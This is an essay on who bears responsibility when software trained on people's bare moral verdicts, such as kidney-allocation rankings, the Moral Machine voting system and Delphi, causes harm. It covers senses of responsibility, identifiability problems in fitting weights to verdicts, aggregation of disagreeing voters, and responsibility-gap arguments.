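# Who is responsible when a machine learns moral decisions from human judgements

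## What it means to train a machine on moral verdicts and to hold someone responsible

Some computer systems make or recommend moral decisions, such as which patient should receive a donated organ. One way to build such a system is to give people many concrete choices, record which option each person thinks is right, and have a learning program find a pattern that reproduces their answers. Usually nobody records people's reasons for their answers. When such a system causes harm, it is hard to settle who is responsible, and philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several incompatible answers.

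In an invented case, a hospital has one kidney and two patients who could receive it. One is 30 and can expect to gain 4 years of life from the transplant. The other is 60 and can expect to gain 9. The hospital ranks its patients with software that learned from the choices of local residents. Each resident looked at pairs of patients and picked the one who should get the kidney, without being asked why. The software puts the 30-year-old first. A transplant coordinator accepts the ranking, and the older patient dies.

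There are five candidates for responsibility. The *respondents* are the residents, whose choices became the training data. The *designer* is the company that chose the data and method and built the system. The *deployer* is the hospital, which put it to use. The *operator* is the coordinator, who was using the system when it produced the ranking. The fifth candidate is the machine. One organization can fill two of these roles, as when a hospital writes its own software.

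Researchers have already built something close to this. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues paid 289 people to choose between fictional kidney patients. Each person saw all 28 pairings of eight patient profiles, and the researchers estimated from the choices how much priority each profile should get. They were much more careful than the invented hospital, testing the result only in simulations and using it only to break ties between plans that gave the same number of transplants. They also wrote that real use would require doctors, policy-makers and patients to take part. In the United States a national network designs the allocation policy, so a real hospital there isn't free to rank patients as it likes, unlike the invented one.

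### Verdicts with and without reasons

A *bare verdict* is a judgement that an act or choice is right, wrong or better, recorded without the reasons for it. A *verdict-trained machine* is a system whose moral decisions come from many bare verdicts. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) describes a website called Who Gets the Kidney? that collected such verdicts by asking participants to choose between two 40-year-old patients. In each pair that the researchers analysed, one patient had more years to live after a transplant and the other had more dependent children. The researchers calculated the percentage of choices in which each participant favoured the longer life. They acknowledge that a participant's actual rule could be stranger. For example, somebody might give kidneys only to patients with more than ten years ahead of them and otherwise choose at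 random, and a percentage would not reveal this.

Asking people for their reasons makes it easier to see what their verdicts alone leave out. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public and had them explain their choices aloud. In one comparison, patient A had more dependents, more years of life to gain and a normal weight, while patient B had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. Fourteen of the 20 chose A. Participant P4 chose A because A was ahead on every factor P4 cared about, and would not look at time on the waiting list. P15 counted three points for A against two for B, then gave extra weight to dependents and years of life. P18 considered waiting time, but judged the two-year difference too small to matter and went by years of life instead.

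These three entries are identical as training data but quite different as guides to the next case. If B had been waiting eight years longer than A, P18 would have had reason to switch, but P4, judging by what P4 said, would not.

The same problem arises in the kidney case. Almost everyone Keswani and colleagues interviewed brought up age without prompting, and those who wanted to use it mostly argued that younger patients would benefit more or would come through surgery better. In the invented case, the younger patient benefits less. A respondent who had always chosen younger patients because they would benefit more would presumably want the kidney to go to the 60-year-old, while one who thinks the young have a stronger claim because they have had less of life would not. Yet the two could give the same verdicts on ordinary pairs of patients. The profiles that Freedman and colleagues used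 gave age, drinking habits and general health but no figure for years gained, so a vote for the 30-year-old could rest on either reason. A designer can distinguish the two reasons by collecting enough pairs in which the younger patient would gain fewer years, but must first suspect that the same verdict can rest on different reasons.

People's moral verdicts are not always fixed, and asking for reasons may change them. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave people some of the same kidney comparisons over ten sessions in two weeks, and the answers were not always stable. In the interview study, four of the 20 people changed their minds about whether some feature mattered while explaining themselves. A system might therefore learn from different verdicts if people had to give reasons for them.

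A machine trained on verdicts also differs from one that follows a rule somebody wrote. If a committee had decided that expected years of life come first and that waiting time breaks ties, the 60-year-old would have received the kidney. If the rule had favoured the young instead, people could have pointed to the sentence that said so and asked the committee about it. In the hospital's system, being 30 outweighs five extra years of life because of numbers that the learning program fitted to the residents' choices, and nobody wrote that as a rule.

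Written rules can also be hard to explain. Freedman and colleagues complain that committees set the priorities in working kidney exchanges ad hoc and that the resulting formula is often opaque. Some methods of learning rules produce a short list of weights that anyone can inspect. But these weights show only how much a factor such as age counts in the ranking, and the designer, who has only the verdicts and not the reasons behind them, may not know why it should count that much.

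### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue about responsibility for machines sometimes mean different things by the word. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) distinguishes eight notions of responsibility, four of which matter most for the kidney case.

*Causal responsibility* means having brought about an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, illustrate it with a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, breaks a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths but is not to blame for them. If she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is also to blame. In the kidney case, the respondents, the company, the hospital, the coordinator and the machine all share causal responsibility for the death, although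 the ranking might well have been the same without any single respondent.

A person or company is *blameworthy* if it is fitting to blame them for what they did, and this depends on details the story leaves out. If the company noticed in testing that its system favoured youth over almost everything else, and sold it anyway, then the company looks blameworthy and the coordinator may not be. But if the screen showed both figures, 9 years and 4, and the coordinator clicked through without reading them, the coordinator may be blameworthy.

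*Answerability* means owing others the reasons for a decision. The dead patient's family will want to know why the kidney went to someone else, and the hospital plausibly owes them an answer even if nobody there did anything wrong. There can also be someone to blame but nobody who can explain the decision, or the reverse. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with swarms of robots in emergencies, separately lists the case in which nobody can legitimately be blamed and the case in which the people involved cannot explain a decision to others.

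*Liability* is a legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty. It can arise without fault. Under strict liability, a party must compensate for harm even if it took every care, and under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm an employee caused. The machine cannot currently be liable. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), existing law treats an AI system like any other object that can cause harm.

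The four senses of responsibility can fall on different parties in a single case. The residents' preference for the young is among the causes of the death. The company is to blame because it knew of the flaw. The hospital bought the system in good faith but still owes the family an explanation, and a court applying strict liability might also order the hospital to pay. Someone who says "the hospital is responsible" could therefore be right about explanation and liability but wrong about blame.

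"Responsibility" can also mean the duties that come with a job, which Lauwaert and Oimann call role responsibility. If a hospital hired a coordinator to check rankings before accepting them, the coordinator has a duty to do so. Role responsibility matters here mainly because people often become blameworthy by neglecting such duties.

### The control condition and the knowledge condition

Philosophers usually consider a person blameworthy only if two conditions are met, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The *control condition* requires that the person had enough freedom and control over what happened. The *knowledge condition*, also called the epistemic condition, requires that the person knew what they were doing, or at least should have known.

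In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a gym wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John controlled his movement, but he seems to have an excuse because he did not know what the button would do. The excuse is weaker if he works at the gym and threw away the instruction booklet unread, or if he ignored a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers accept that ignorance excuses a person only partly, or not at all, when it is their own fault.

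The coordinator is in something like John's position. The coordinator deliberately accepted the ranking but may not have known that this meant passing over the patient with more to gain. Whether that ignorance excuses the coordinator depends on what the screen showed, what training the hospital gave, and how much time there was to look. The same test applies to the hospital's managers, who may not have asked what the software had learned before they bought it.

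Whether the designer is responsible depends on how specific the designer's knowledge had to be. Some philosophers hold that a person must have believed that an event of exactly the kind that occurred might result. Others think a more general belief is enough, such as that somebody might get hurt, and many refer to what a person could reasonably have foreseen. Nobody at the company foresaw that a 60-year-old with 9 years to gain would lose out to a 30-year-old with 4, but anybody there could have foreseen that a system built from unexplained choices would sometimes rank patients badly. The designer therefore has an excuse if responsibility requires the specific belief, but probably not if something more general is enough.

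Writers also disagree about whether responsibility requires continuing control. The company's control over individual rankings more or less ended when it delivered the software. Some writers conclude that the company is not responsible, because they think a person must be able to influence a process while it is running to be responsible for it. Lauwaert and Oimann disagree, and give the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk of a seizure, drives anyway, loses control of the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at the moment of impact, but few people would say that this removes the driver's responsibility, because the driver weighed the risk and chose to take it.

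The coordinator did have control at the last moment, at least in the sense that they could reject the ranking, but it is unclear how much that freedom is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) cites American judges who relied on software risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them. The judges could have ignored any score, but they had little basis for deciding which ones to ignore.

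Several parties may also partly meet the conditions. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and weak follow-up of accident reports, and the two researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It is likely to arise when a death involves a software company, a hospital, a coordinator and hundreds of residents.

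### Why the missing reasons might matter

Bare verdicts could make each of these questions harder. The designer does not know why the respondents chose as they did, and so may be unable to foresee where their pattern of choices will give a result they would reject. The operator sees a ranking without the grounds for it, and so has little basis for judging whether it is sound. Deferring to it may even be a relief, as it would be for the interviewee P3, who expected to trust a fair computer's answer and "not feel guilty". The patient, or the patient's family, loses the chance of an answer. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Goetze, 2023) compares two people who are refused a loan: one can ask the bank employee who refused it for the reasons, dispute them and go to a supervisor, while the other was refused by a computer and may have nobody to ask. None of this is certain. A designer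 might learn enough by testing, and an explanation put together afterwards might satisfy a family without being true.

### The main positions

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the less people can control a machine, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. He called the result a responsibility gap. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, holds the opposite, that there is an abundance of responsibility. Lauwaert and Oimann think that people who knowingly take the risk of using an autonomous system are responsible for the harm it does if they foresaw that kind of harm or should have. Goetze wants makers and users to take responsibility even when they are not clearly to blame, by explaining, apologising and repairing, much as parents do when their child has done damage. Another position is that the operator is responsible, provided the system gives reasons the operator can check.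 Some writers would hold the machine itself responsible, alongside people or instead of them. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, argue that the control and knowledge conditions, as philosophers usually state them, do not rule this out in principle, and look for the obstacle elsewhere. One could also hold that the respondents share the blame, since the machine learned its preference for the young from them.

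## How verdicts become a machine's decisions and who chooses at each step

The residents in the kidney case only picked a patient in each pair. Other people chose the pairs, the residents, the form of the answers, the kind of pattern to look for and how to combine the answers when residents disagreed. Somebody at the hospital then decided to use the result to rank real patients. A different decision on any of these points could have sent the kidney to the other patient.

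The same choices are easy to see in an older system that chose whom a self-driving car should kill. Its data came from the Moral Machine, a website built by MIT researchers, where visitors judged what a car with failed brakes should do. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) turned those judgements into a working program and published every step in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. Researchers still use the Moral Machine data. For example, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits new models to it.

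### Choosing the questions

The program describes each outcome of a crash by 22 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 kinds of character, including men, pregnant women, female doctors and dogs. The designers added the total number of characters as a 23rd. The program can use only these features. It can take sex and profession into account because the makers of the website varied them, but not a pedestrian's chance of survival, which they left out. Noothigattu and colleagues admit to doubts about both choices.

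The designers' choice of which characters to show people affects what the program decides. In The Outline's *What would the average human do?*, a reporter asked Ariel Procaccia, one of the designers, whom the program would kill in a series of cases. It would kill one person rather than two, a criminal rather than someone who was not a criminal, and a homeless person rather than someone with a home. If the website had never shown homeless characters, the program would have learned nothing about them. Lawmakers can also take such choices away from designers. The Outline points out that Germany's guidelines for self-driving cars forbid decisions about human safety based on age, gender or disability, which would rule this program out.

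In the kidney case, the company included age among the facts it showed residents. If it had shown them only years of life gained and time on the waiting list, the software could not have favoured the 30-year-old for being young.

### Recruiting the respondents

In the Moral Machine data, 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 comparisons. These people were visitors to the site, so the sample leaves out people without internet access and people with no interest in the subject. Noothigattu and colleagues also worry that some visitors knew little about the dilemmas or answered without much thought.

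For a program that allocates donated food in Pittsburgh, some of the same researchers instead recruited a few dozen people with a stake in the decisions: donors, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and staff of the charity 412 Food Rescue. Many of them answered up to 100 comparisons, against an average of about 14 on the Moral Machine, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

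A hospital could ask local residents, transplant surgeons or the people on its own waiting list, and these groups may disagree about how much a patient's age should matter. The software's designer usually recruits the participants, but the hospital can require a particular group when it orders the software. The residents have no say in who else is asked.

### Recording the verdicts

Respondents can choose only among the answers the designer offers. A Moral Machine session consisted of 13 dilemmas with two outcomes each, and the site recorded which outcome the visitor preferred. A visitor who thought that sex should make no difference could not say so directly. If that visitor happened to save women in two dilemmas out of three, the data would show a slight preference for women.

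The way a designer presents a dilemma can also affect people's answers. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people chose differently when they acted out a moral dilemma in virtual reality than when they read it as text. Some people change their answers from one session to the next even when the format stays the same. A designer who records one answer per person treats it as that person's settled view.

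### Fitting a model to each person

Noothigattu and colleagues represent each voter by a list of weights, one per feature. If an outcome has features x₁, x₂ and so on, and the voter's weights are β₁, β₂ and so on, the voter's score for that outcome is

β · x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds a random error to each score. The errors follow a bell curve with variance ½, which makes the variance of the difference between two scores exactly 1. The probability that the voter picks outcome x over outcome z is then

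P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It turns a score difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 into 84% and a difference of 2 into 98%. The program looks for the weights that make the voter's recorded choices as probable as possible, taken together.

The formula assumes that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A fifth child counts as much as the first, and crossing illegally counts against a child as much as against an adult. The formula therefore can't represent a voter who would forgive children, but not adults, for jaywalking. The designers chose this form partly because it lets a computer fit more than a million voters quickly. A richer model would need new methods and could well rank some cases differently.

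The designers tested how many answers such a model needs by inventing voters whose true weights they knew. The group decision based on the learned weights matched the one based on the true weights 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. Real voters had given about 14 answers each, which the designers concede may be too few to model individuals accurately. They report that later work improved predictions by also using information from other voters to model each one.

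### Why more kidney verdicts may not help

Paying for more answers can fix a shortage of them, but the kidney case can go wrong in a way that more answers of the same kind will never correct.

Suppose the company fits one model of this type to all its residents together. Its two features are how many decades younger one patient is than the other and how many more years of life that patient would gain. Suppose the company also used a simple formula to fill in the years gained, so that in the profiles it showed residents, a 30-year-old always gains 12 years, a 40-year-old 10, a 50-year-old 8, a 60-year-old 6 and a 70-year-old 4. In every pair, the younger patient then gains two more years for each decade of age difference.

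Two different rules might explain the residents' choices. The age rule gives a patient 0.5 points for each decade of youth, and the benefit rule gives 0.25 points for each year gained. Neither rule gives points for the other factor. The table shows the younger patient's lead in points under each rule and the predicted share of residents who will choose that patient.

| Pair of patients | Lead under age rule | Lead under benefit rule | Predicted share choosing the younger |
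|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30 gains 12 years; age 60 gains 6 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 | 93% under both |
| Age 40 gains 10 years; age 50 gains 8 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 69% under both |
| Age 30 gains 12 years; age 70 gains 4 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 8 × 0.25 = 2 | 98% under both |
| The real decision: age 30 gains 4 years; age 60 gains 9 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | −5 × 0.25 = −1.25 | 93% under age rule, 11% under benefit rule |

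The rules agree on every pair that the residents saw and disagree about the two real patients. There are also endlessly many rules in between. Write *a* for the points per decade of youth and *b* for the points per year gained. In the training pairs, a patient who is D decades younger always gains 2D more years, so the lead is

aD + b(2D) = (a + 2b)D.

Only the sum a + 2b affects the fit, so any two weights for which it equals 0.5 explain the residents' choices equally well. A million more verdicts on such pairs would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not show how to divide it between age and benefit. The usual test would not reveal the problem either. If the company held back a tenth of the verdicts and checked its predictions against them, the age rule and the benefit rule would score the same.

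When more than one pair of weights fits the data, the software still has to choose one. Many fitting programs choose the pair with the smallest sum of squares. With youth in decades and benefit in years, that pair is a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. The 30-year-old's lead is then 3 × 0.1 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.7, and the kidney goes to the 60-year-old. If an engineer enters benefit in decades as well, the weights become about 0.48 for youth and 0.10 for benefit. The lead is then 3 × 0.48 − 0.5 × 0.10, or about 1.4, and the kidney goes to the 30-year-old. The engineer has decided which patient gets the kidney by choosing a unit of measurement, probably without knowing it.

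The company can fix this by asking about a pair in which the younger patient would benefit less, such as the pair in the real case. If 30% of residents chose the younger patient, the model would need 3a − 5b to be about −0.52. Together with a + 2b = 0.5, this gives a of about 0.13 and b of about 0.18, so the model would rank the 60-year-old first. Two patients of the same age with different benefits would also work, because the age rule predicts an even split, while the benefit rule predicts that most people will choose the one who gains more.

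Even this question separates only the two features the company thought of. Residents who picked younger patients may have been thinking of the children those patients were likely to have at home. To find out, the company would have to add dependents to the profiles, vary them independently of age, and do the same for every other reason it could think of.

The makers of the Moral Machine varied most features separately, using some dilemmas that differ mainly along one dimension, such as sex or age, and others that contain random mixtures of characters. One exact overlap remains, because the total number of characters is always the sum of the counts of the 20 character types. Somebody could raise the weight on the total and lower the weight on every character type by the same amount without changing any ranking. This doesn't affect the decisions, since the total will equal the sum in every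 future crash too, but nobody can tell from the weights how much a voter cared about the number of characters and how much about which characters they were. In the kidney case, the overlap exists only in the training pairs and need not hold for later patients, so a patient could miss out on the kidney because of it.

### Combining people who disagree

After fitting a list of weights for each voter, Noothigattu and colleagues average the lists. With N voters, the combined weights are

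β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N,

where each β now stands for one voter's whole list. Faced with a new dilemma, the program calculates β̄ · x for every available outcome and picks the highest. The designers wanted a single summary because a car with failed brakes has no time to consult a million models. They also prove that, once there is a single model of this kind, most common voting rules would accept the outcome with the highest score. What matters is therefore the decision to average, and the designers made it.

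The designers tested how much averaging loses. On 3,000 dilemmas, they compared the choice based on the averaged weights to the winner of a simulated election among the voters' separate models, in which each outcome earned points according to its place in each ranking. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1% when there were ten. Both sides of the comparison came from fitted models, so these figures do not measure how often the program matched people's verdicts. The designers say they had no way of knowing what the actual 1.3 million people would have chosen together.

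The best argument for averaging is that careless visitors err in different directions, so their mistakes cancel and the average may be better than any one visitor's judgement. But averaging does not remove a prejudice that most visitors share, such as a willingness to sacrifice the homeless. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Outline that a program built this way reproduces the morals of a large crowd, good or bad.

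Averaging can also produce a rule that nobody holds. If one resident follows the age rule and another follows the benefit rule, their average gives 0.25 points per decade of youth and 0.125 per year gained. In the real case, the 30-year-old wins narrowly, by 3 × 0.25 − 5 × 0.125 = 0.125 points. Under the averaged rule, a decade of youth is worth two years of benefit, although each resident thought one of those factors was irrelevant.

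Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study a population split into two groups whose members all agree with one another. Even when everyone answers honestly, the smaller group gets its way in less than its share of the disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes when the two groups' lists of weights, drawn as arrows, are at right angles, but only about 13% when the angle between them is 150 degrees. People might also exaggerate their views to pull the average their way. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever this exaggeration reaches a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Real groups are less uniform and usually cannot state their weights directly, so the exact numbers should not be taken as predictions.

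If the median of each weight is used instead, an individual has no incentive to exaggerate, but in this two-group model the majority always wins, even if everyone is honest. Using the weights of one person picked at random gives the minority its fair share on average and makes lying pointless, but it leaves a serious decision to chance and ignores everyone else.

Designers, rather than the people who answered the questions, also decide what counts as a voter and how it votes. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* gives each country a single list of 24 weights and leaves out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete answers or a badly fitting model. Each of the remaining 137 countries counts as one voter, regardless of size. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) also treats country models as voters, but applies voting rules over 100 successive decisions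 and compares the results with those of one combined model. A country approves every option that scores above its average in one setting, and only its top two in another.

### Setting the system to work

Noothigattu and colleagues intended their program as a last resort, for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and the law gives no answer. They call it a proof of concept but write that it can arguably make credible decisions. Procaccia was more cautious, telling The Outline, "We are not saying that the system is ready for deployment."

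The deployer decides how much influence the output has. Freedman and colleagues used their kidney weights only to break ties between transplant plans, but the invented hospital uses its software to rank every patient. The hospital might also compare whole plans by adding up the weights of the patients in each. Noothigattu and colleagues give a reason to distrust such sums. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, that does not mean saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. A hospital that assumed it did could choose to save one young patient over eight old ones, though no respondent had made that judgement.

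### Delphi and judgements in ordinary language

The Moral Machine program needs a list of features, but Delphi, a research system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, takes a situation described in a few words and gives a judgement. It answers that "helping a friend" is good and that "helping a friend spread fake news" is bad. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe how they built and tested Delphi.

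Delphi's developers trained it on 1.7 million judgements, which they call the Commonsense Norm Bank. They took these from four existing datasets, so other researchers had already chosen the situations and hired the people who judged them. Those people were mostly educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. According to Talat and colleagues, the situations came partly or wholly from Reddit, and some of the judgements are hardly moral ones. For example, Delphi labels it "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy.

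The designers also rewrote the data. They took a rule such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", automatically generated an opposite statement, and attached an answer rejecting it. For some situations that people had only marked as acceptable or unacceptable, the designers supplied the wording of the judgement from a list they had written. Much of what Delphi learned from is therefore an altered version of what respondents said.

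The researchers started with a language model that had 11 billion adjustable numbers and was already trained to answer common-sense questions. Over about 72 hours, they adjusted those numbers so that the model reproduced the recorded judgements. Nobody can inspect 11 billion numbers as they could 23 weights.

On examples kept out of training, Delphi's answers matched people's judgements 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, scored 79.5% on the same kind of test without being shown examples. The comparison favours Delphi, which was trained on judgements from the same sources, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The score also depends on the researchers' decision to treat "good" and "up to you" as one category when they measured the general direction of an answer, because the line between the two is often unclear.

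Jiang and colleagues also looked for failures. They combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, producing about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected a right in 1.3% of cases overall, but in about 6% of cases involving people's wealth or class. When the researchers wrote that people *should* have each right, the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi seems to have learned partly how the poor are treated and partly how people think they should be treated. It also called eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there find this offensive.

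The team tried to correct Delphi in two ways. First, it collected new judgements on questions that Delphi had got wrong in a public demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and trained on those too. This cut the failures on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. Second, it added ten written principles, such as "do not kill", drawn from the philosopher Bernard Gert, and used a program to find the answer that best fits both the principles and Delphi's own judgements. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on difficult, morally charged questions but fell by 2 on ordinary ones. The team chose the principles and decided how much weight to give them and Delphi's judgements. It says it was not endorsing Gert's theory and that other rules would also have worked.

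### Whether predicting a verdict amounts to giving one

Talat, Blix and their co-authors wrote about an earlier version of Delphi, but their main objection applies to any machine trained on people's verdicts. They compare the method with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close. People could check that average by weighing the ox, but they have no such check for an average of moral verdicts, which shows only what people at one time and place tended to think. They give the example of prejudice against Roma, which most people in parts of Europe hold. A machine trained on those people's verdicts could learn it.

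They also think it matters that the machine produces judgements rather than statistics. A survey might report that 70% of people consider something wrong, whereas Delphi outputs "It's wrong", which amounts to an instruction not to do it. They argue that the people who supplied the data have lost control of it. Each person could have been asked to defend a judgement, but the machine applies their answers to situations they never saw and presents the results as a common sense "which no one individual holds or is accountable for." They add that moral views improve through argument, which isn't possible with an average of people's answers.

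Training rewards Delphi for giving a high probability to the recorded judgements, so where respondents disagree, its most likely answer should be roughly the most common one. "Average" is therefore not quite accurate, but the objection still applies, because a one-line answer leaves out the minority's view either way. When nobody has judged a situation, there is no majority, and Delphi extends a pattern from other cases.

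The Delphi team replies that the system only describes morality. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), an earlier paper on the system, states that the aim is a descriptive model of people's moral common sense, and that conclusions about how anyone ought to act would need further arguments. The approach follows the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements of particular cases and look for the patterns they share. Rawls later added that general principles of justice must be able to correct those patterns, and the team agrees. They also defend learning from examples, arguing that scientists should not impose their own moral principles on everyone else. In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday ethical decisions.

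Jiang and colleagues have a point that if a few programmers had written Delphi's rules, its answers would have come from even fewer people. But the designers still used their own judgement when they chose datasets, labels and remedies, and they accept that some of these choices were unavoidable. Talat and colleagues allow that a model of this kind might help researchers describe what people think, provided it holds up when checked against surveys and other established methods.

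The disagreement is mostly about how the judgements are used, and the reply is much stronger for a research project than for a hospital. A researcher can publish the finding that residents tend to favour younger patients without recommending that anyone act on it. At the invented hospital, somebody decided that the residents' choices between imaginary patients were a good enough reason to pass over a real patient.

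## The view that no one is fully responsible

People made choices at every stage of building the hospital's system, but it does not follow that any of them is to blame for the older patient's death. Perhaps everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have known that the software would put this 30-year-old ahead of this 60-year-old. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines would cause more and more harms of this sort, and that blaming anyone for them would be unjust.

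### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary products. The instructions for a product tell its owner what it will do, which gives the owner control over it and therefore responsibility for it. An owner who burns the house down with a working candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. But nobody can write such instructions for a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns. The argument runs roughly as follows:

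1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The people who make and operate a learning machine sometimes cannot predict or control what it does on a particular occasion.
3. The machine is not a fit target for blame either.
4. Therefore, learning machines will cause some harms for which there is nobody it would be fair to blame.

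Matthias spends most of the paper on the second premise. In one example, the lifts in an office tower learn by trial and error where to wait for passengers. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach a minimum in the long run, but this does not help it predict that particular wait. It also cannot eliminate such errors without stopping the lifts from learning.

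Matthias accepts that a company might be to blame for selling these lifts without warning buyers of the danger, but he treats this as a separate question from who is responsible for the half-hour wait. Many of his critics think the question about selling the lifts is the one that matters.

He also accepts that some losses have always been nobody's fault. For example, a technician on Earth may be steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, society bears the loss. He worries that such cases will multiply because people will not want to give up learning machines.

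### Weapons and the wish to punish

Matthias assumes the third premise, but Sparrow (2007) argues for it in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have put down their weapons and are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow thinks there may be nobody to charge for the aircraft's attack.

The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk, much as an officer who fires artillery accepts that a shell may land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for existing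 weapons, but that blaming the officer becomes unfair once weapons really choose their own targets. He also argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering. Destroying the aircraft would not punish it unless it could suffer in a way that might move us to sympathy.

Sparrow draws a stronger conclusion than Matthias. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, partly out of respect for the enemy. He also holds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why that person acted. He concludes that using a type of weapon is wrong if it typically makes this impossible.

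Sparrow supports the argument by comparing autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too young to be fully responsible but independent enough that their commanders do not control them. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, use the same example to reach the opposite conclusion. They expect most people to hold the officer responsible if a child soldier kills civilians, since the officer armed the child knowing what might happen. That seems the more natural reaction. Sparrow answers that it blames the officer for someone else's decisions.

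Only part of this argument applies to the hospital. The dead patient's family seems as entitled to an answer as a soldier's relatives. But the kidney software adds up points using fixed weights, and Sparrow thinks that whoever puts a machine with so little independence to use remains responsible for it. The coordinator's situation is closer to that of the fighter pilots he discusses. A pilot may make the final decision on whether to fire while relying on a computer to tell friend from foe. If the computer is wrong, Sparrow doubts that we can simply blame the pilot.

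Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates paying for harm from being punished for it. He thinks gaps in compensation are fairly easy to fill, for example through strict liability or a public insurance fund, but gaps in punishment are harder. He cites psychological research suggesting that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. A robot lacks the beliefs and intentions that would make it deserve this, and its makers usually did not intend the harm and were not reckless or grossly negligent. Any remaining fault may be spread over a large team and amount to much less than the harm seems to call for. People will then want to punish somebody but find no proper target, which Danaher calls a *retribution gap*.

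Danaher accepts the objection that if nobody deserves punishment, then nobody is escaping punishment they deserve, so even a firm believer in retribution has no complaint. He worries about what people will do when their wish to punish goes unsatisfied. They might lose faith in the law or pick a scapegoat, and the coordinator would be an easy one, having accepted the ranking.

Danaher also considers making senior managers answer for their companies' robots as commanders answer for their troops. This might work if everyone knew the rule in advance, but it can be unjust. The Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

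### Testing the argument on the kidney software

Training a machine on bare verdicts makes Matthias's second premise more plausible in one way and less plausible in another.

This view is more plausible because nobody at the company wrote the software's rule. Matthias points out that people can train a neural network, a program that stores what it has learned as numerical weights, to draw distinctions that they could not put into a rule. Danaher adds that a machine that learns moral rules may pick up on a feature of its surroundings that nobody had noticed. The kidney software would be doing this if it favoured younger patients when the residents cared about how much patients would benefit.

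On the other hand, the company built the kidney software to match ordinary people's judgements. A lift that learns by trial and error may try anything that could shorten the wait, but a program trained to match people's judgements should mostly give answers they would expect, as Delphi and the models for donated food did in tests. The kidney software also stops learning before the hospital installs it, so the company can enter any pair of patients in advance and see the same answer the hospital would get, which the maker of the lifts cannot do.

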